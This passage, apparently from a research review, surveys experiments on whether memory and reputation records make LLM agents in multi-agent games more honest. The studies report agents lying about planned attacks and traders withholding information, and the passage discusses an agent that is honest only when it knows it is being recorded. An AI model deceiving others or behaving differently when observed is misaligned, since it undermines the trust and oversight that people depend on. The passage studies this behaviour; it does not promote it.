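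When partners changed, the models cooperated less with a player that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no history. Against a player that had just defected, they defected 80 to 100 percent of the time. The models therefore treated newcomers better than players with a good recent record, whereas newcomers are supposed to be treated worse so that players have less reason to reset their identities.

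A short record can also make a fair player look bad, because it may show that the player defected but not whether they were punishing a cheat. The fuller history included that information, yet cooperation was, if anything, lower. The difference was small compared with the variation in the results. In further tests on the prisoner's dilemma, longer records also went with less cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may handle long histories poorly. If so, giving an agent a more complete memory may not improve its judgement of others.

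### Memory among agents that can attack

Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, studied a game in which twenty agents, all running GPT-5 mini, built industry and armies over up to 40 turns while using up a shared natural resource. An agent could attack a neighbour with a smaller army and take some of that neighbour's industry. If the resource ran out, every agent lost.

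In most runs, agents could declare whom they would attack on the next turn, or that they would attack nobody. Allowing these declarations reduced how often the resource ran out, from 40 to 7 percent of runs. But attacks rose from 303 to 334 per run, and the share of agents that survived fell from 65 to 35 percent.

In some runs, each agent also received a summary of how truthful each neighbour's past declarations were. This summary is much closer to a reputation for honesty than the records in Avalon or CoopEval.

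| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Agents surviving, no permission to lie | 26% | 32% |
| Agents surviving, prompt permits lying | 40% | 47% |
| Resource remaining, no permission to lie | 40% | 54% |
| Resource remaining, prompt permits lying | 46% | 61% |
| Runs in which the resource ran out | 13% | 0% |

Memory improved all these outcomes, but it barely changed the number of attacks or the overall rate of lying. About 44 percent of declarations were false when the prompt did not permit lying, and about 65 percent when it did. Adding a sentence that permitted lying therefore affected honesty far more than keeping a record that neighbours could read.

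If agents lied as much as before, the better outcomes are hard to attribute to honesty. The summaries may have helped agents decide which declarations to ignore, or the extra text may have changed how they used the resource for some other reason. The totals are consistent with either explanation.

Agents seldom promised peace and then attacked, and this kind of lie did become rarer with memory. Such betrayals made up between 0.4 and 2 percent of all declarations, but that is not the share of peace promises that agents broke. If agents rarely promised peace, their promises could be unreliable even with so few betrayals.

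The most common lies were announcing an attack and then not attacking, or announcing one target and striking another. Some of these may have been honest changes of plan, since an agent declared its target a turn ahead and the target could strengthen its army in the meantime. These changes would still have counted against the agent in the summary of truthfulness.

### A history of what had worked

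Agents given information about the past can also be less open. Galanis had groups of three AI traders bet on whether a company's profits would pass a target. Each trader held part of the information needed to answer, and in half of the set-ups the traders could post public comments. After 1,772 markets, Galanis ran another 1,728 in which the traders first read a summary of the earlier results.

With the summary, traders' public comments became shorter relative to their private reasoning, and "direct deception" increased. Galanis measured deception by asking another AI model how much a trader's comment revealed about its private information, so the measure also depends on what traders left out. Market prices did not become more accurate.

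The summary these traders saw described in general terms which conditions had affected accuracy and profits in earlier markets. It did not record anyone's honesty, so traders could not use it to identify liars and had no reason to fear that it would expose them. The result suggests that information about the past can affect senders as well as receivers, but it is not evidence that reputations fail. The comparison is also imperfect, because all the markets with the summary came after all those without it.

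The traders' comments raise a further doubt about whether such agents plan ahead. A sender must do so for the threat of losing its reputation to deter it. The traders were more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even in markets that always lasted nine rounds. Galanis interprets this as pattern matching, as though the traders expected the market to end in those rounds. But the third trader always moved in those rounds, so its place in the order may explain part of the pattern. The stronger evidence from Galanis is that traders did not become more open on their own last turn, when they no longer had anything to gain by hiding what they knew.

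### How a record can mislead

Agents often receive summaries because a full history would be too long, and a summary can leave out what matters most. Suppose a sender has made 95 routine statements, all true, and five threats, all bluffs. A summary saying the sender was truthful 95 percent of the time would be correct but would badly mislead a receiver facing the sixth threat. The five-turn memories in Payne's crisis games had a similar weakness.

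Repeatedly rewriting memories adds errors. In *When Agents Lie*, agents updated their comments on one another after every round. If each update had a 3 percent chance of losing an important fact, that fact would have a 54 percent chance of surviving 20 updates.

Forgetting does not always weaken the incentive to be honest. In Sartori's example, challengers ignore a bluffer for only two disputes, so they would only need to remember the last few disputes to carry out the punishment. A short memory is more dangerous when the sender is waiting to tell one large lie, because the evidence that would have exposed the lie may have dropped out of the record.

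Many entries in a shared record would come from interested parties, and an accusation of lying is itself cheap talk. Suppose that one threat in five is a bluff, that everyone who meets a bluff reports it, and that a quarter of those who meet an honest threat falsely report a bluff to discredit the sender. A report then means that the sender bluffed only half the time:

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.5.

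If every rival complained regardless of what had happened, later receivers would learn nothing from complaints. A record of the original statement, with independent evidence of what followed, is more useful than either side's assessment of the statement.

Anyone who can alter an agent's stored notes can give a liar a clean history or an honest sender a bad one. False accusations weaken deterrence as much as missing ones do, because a sender that expects a bad record whatever it does has no good reputation to protect. The receiving agent can't easily detect the change, since the altered notes may be all it has. Copies held by several parties make changes easier to detect, and a digital signature can show that a text is the one its author signed, but neither proves that the text was true when written.

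Reputation can deter a sender from lying only if the sender knows its statements are being recorded. But a record made under those conditions shows how the sender behaves when it expects others to check, and may be a poor guide to what it says in a private channel. A sender that can tell which conversations are recorded can be honest in those and lie in the rest. A receiver should therefore ask whether the present message will be recorded on the same terms as the earlier ones.

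### Discipline or imitation?

An AI sender that sees a record of past lies may take it as a warning that others will remember what it says. It may also treat the lies as examples to follow, because language models tend to continue the patterns in the text they receive. If an agent reads that everyone promises to order the cheap dish and then orders the expensive one, it might conclude that this is how to play.

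Simple copying of the notes cannot account for the results. GPT-5.2's behaviour as a diner would fit copying, but it had broken 90 percent of its announcements before it had any notes to copy. Claude became honest after reading in its notes that everyone else had lied. In the game with the shared pool, both models moved away from the false announcements in their notes.

The evidence that concern for reputation makes agents lie less is no better. Claude's change came after other players' lies were exposed, and nothing in its prompt suggested that its own lies would matter later. In the sustainability game, agents could reasonably expect neighbours to learn of their lies, but the overall rate of lying did not fall. Only betrayals after a promise of peace, which were already rare, became rarer, as would be expected if agents feared for their reputations.

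An experiment could test whether memory affects honesty because senders expect later partners to see their record, or because senders copy the examples they read. Some senders would read a history full of lies and others a history full of kept promises. Half of each group would be told that later partners will see what they say and do. If concern for their record keeps senders honest, those who are told this should lie less, whichever history they read. If senders copy examples, those who read the history of lies should lie more, whether or not later partners will see their record.

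Current evidence suggests that memory affects how agents treat others more than it makes them honest. The change in treatment is not always an improvement, as the Avalon teams and the treatment of cooperative players in CoopEval show. The three models in *When Agents Lie* responded very differently to the same kind of notes, so an operator that adds memory to its agents should test how it affects both honesty and treatment of others in the models it uses.

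### How much this says about crises

Most of these games differ greatly from a confrontation between armed rivals. A diner that believes a false promise loses a few points and plays again. After each round, everyone learns exactly what the others did, so even successful bluffs are exposed. Players also face each other for ten rounds, which gives them far more practice than most governments get with a single rival.

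Agents in the sustainability game can attack each other, but their declarations are not deterrent threats. An agent that says "I will attack you next turn" gives its target no way to avoid a fight by holding back, unlike the defender in the valley. In the main runs, agents could lie about their intentions but had no hidden strength to exaggerate, because they could see their neighbours' armies and the larger army always won.

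Payne's games included conditional threats, but the agents had short memories and there were few runs. None of the studies with longer records tests whether an agent with a history of honest statements can convince a rival that it is stronger than it looks. Such a test would require hidden capabilities and some way for the truth to come out afterwards.

The receivers' mistakes are more likely to carry over to a crisis than the rates of lying are. An agent that confuses honesty with goodwill, or treats a record in one role as a guide to behavior in another, could make the same mistake when judging a rival's threats. The rates of lying changed sharply with the game and the wording of the prompt, so a low rate among diners is no reason to expect the same model to be honest in a crisis.
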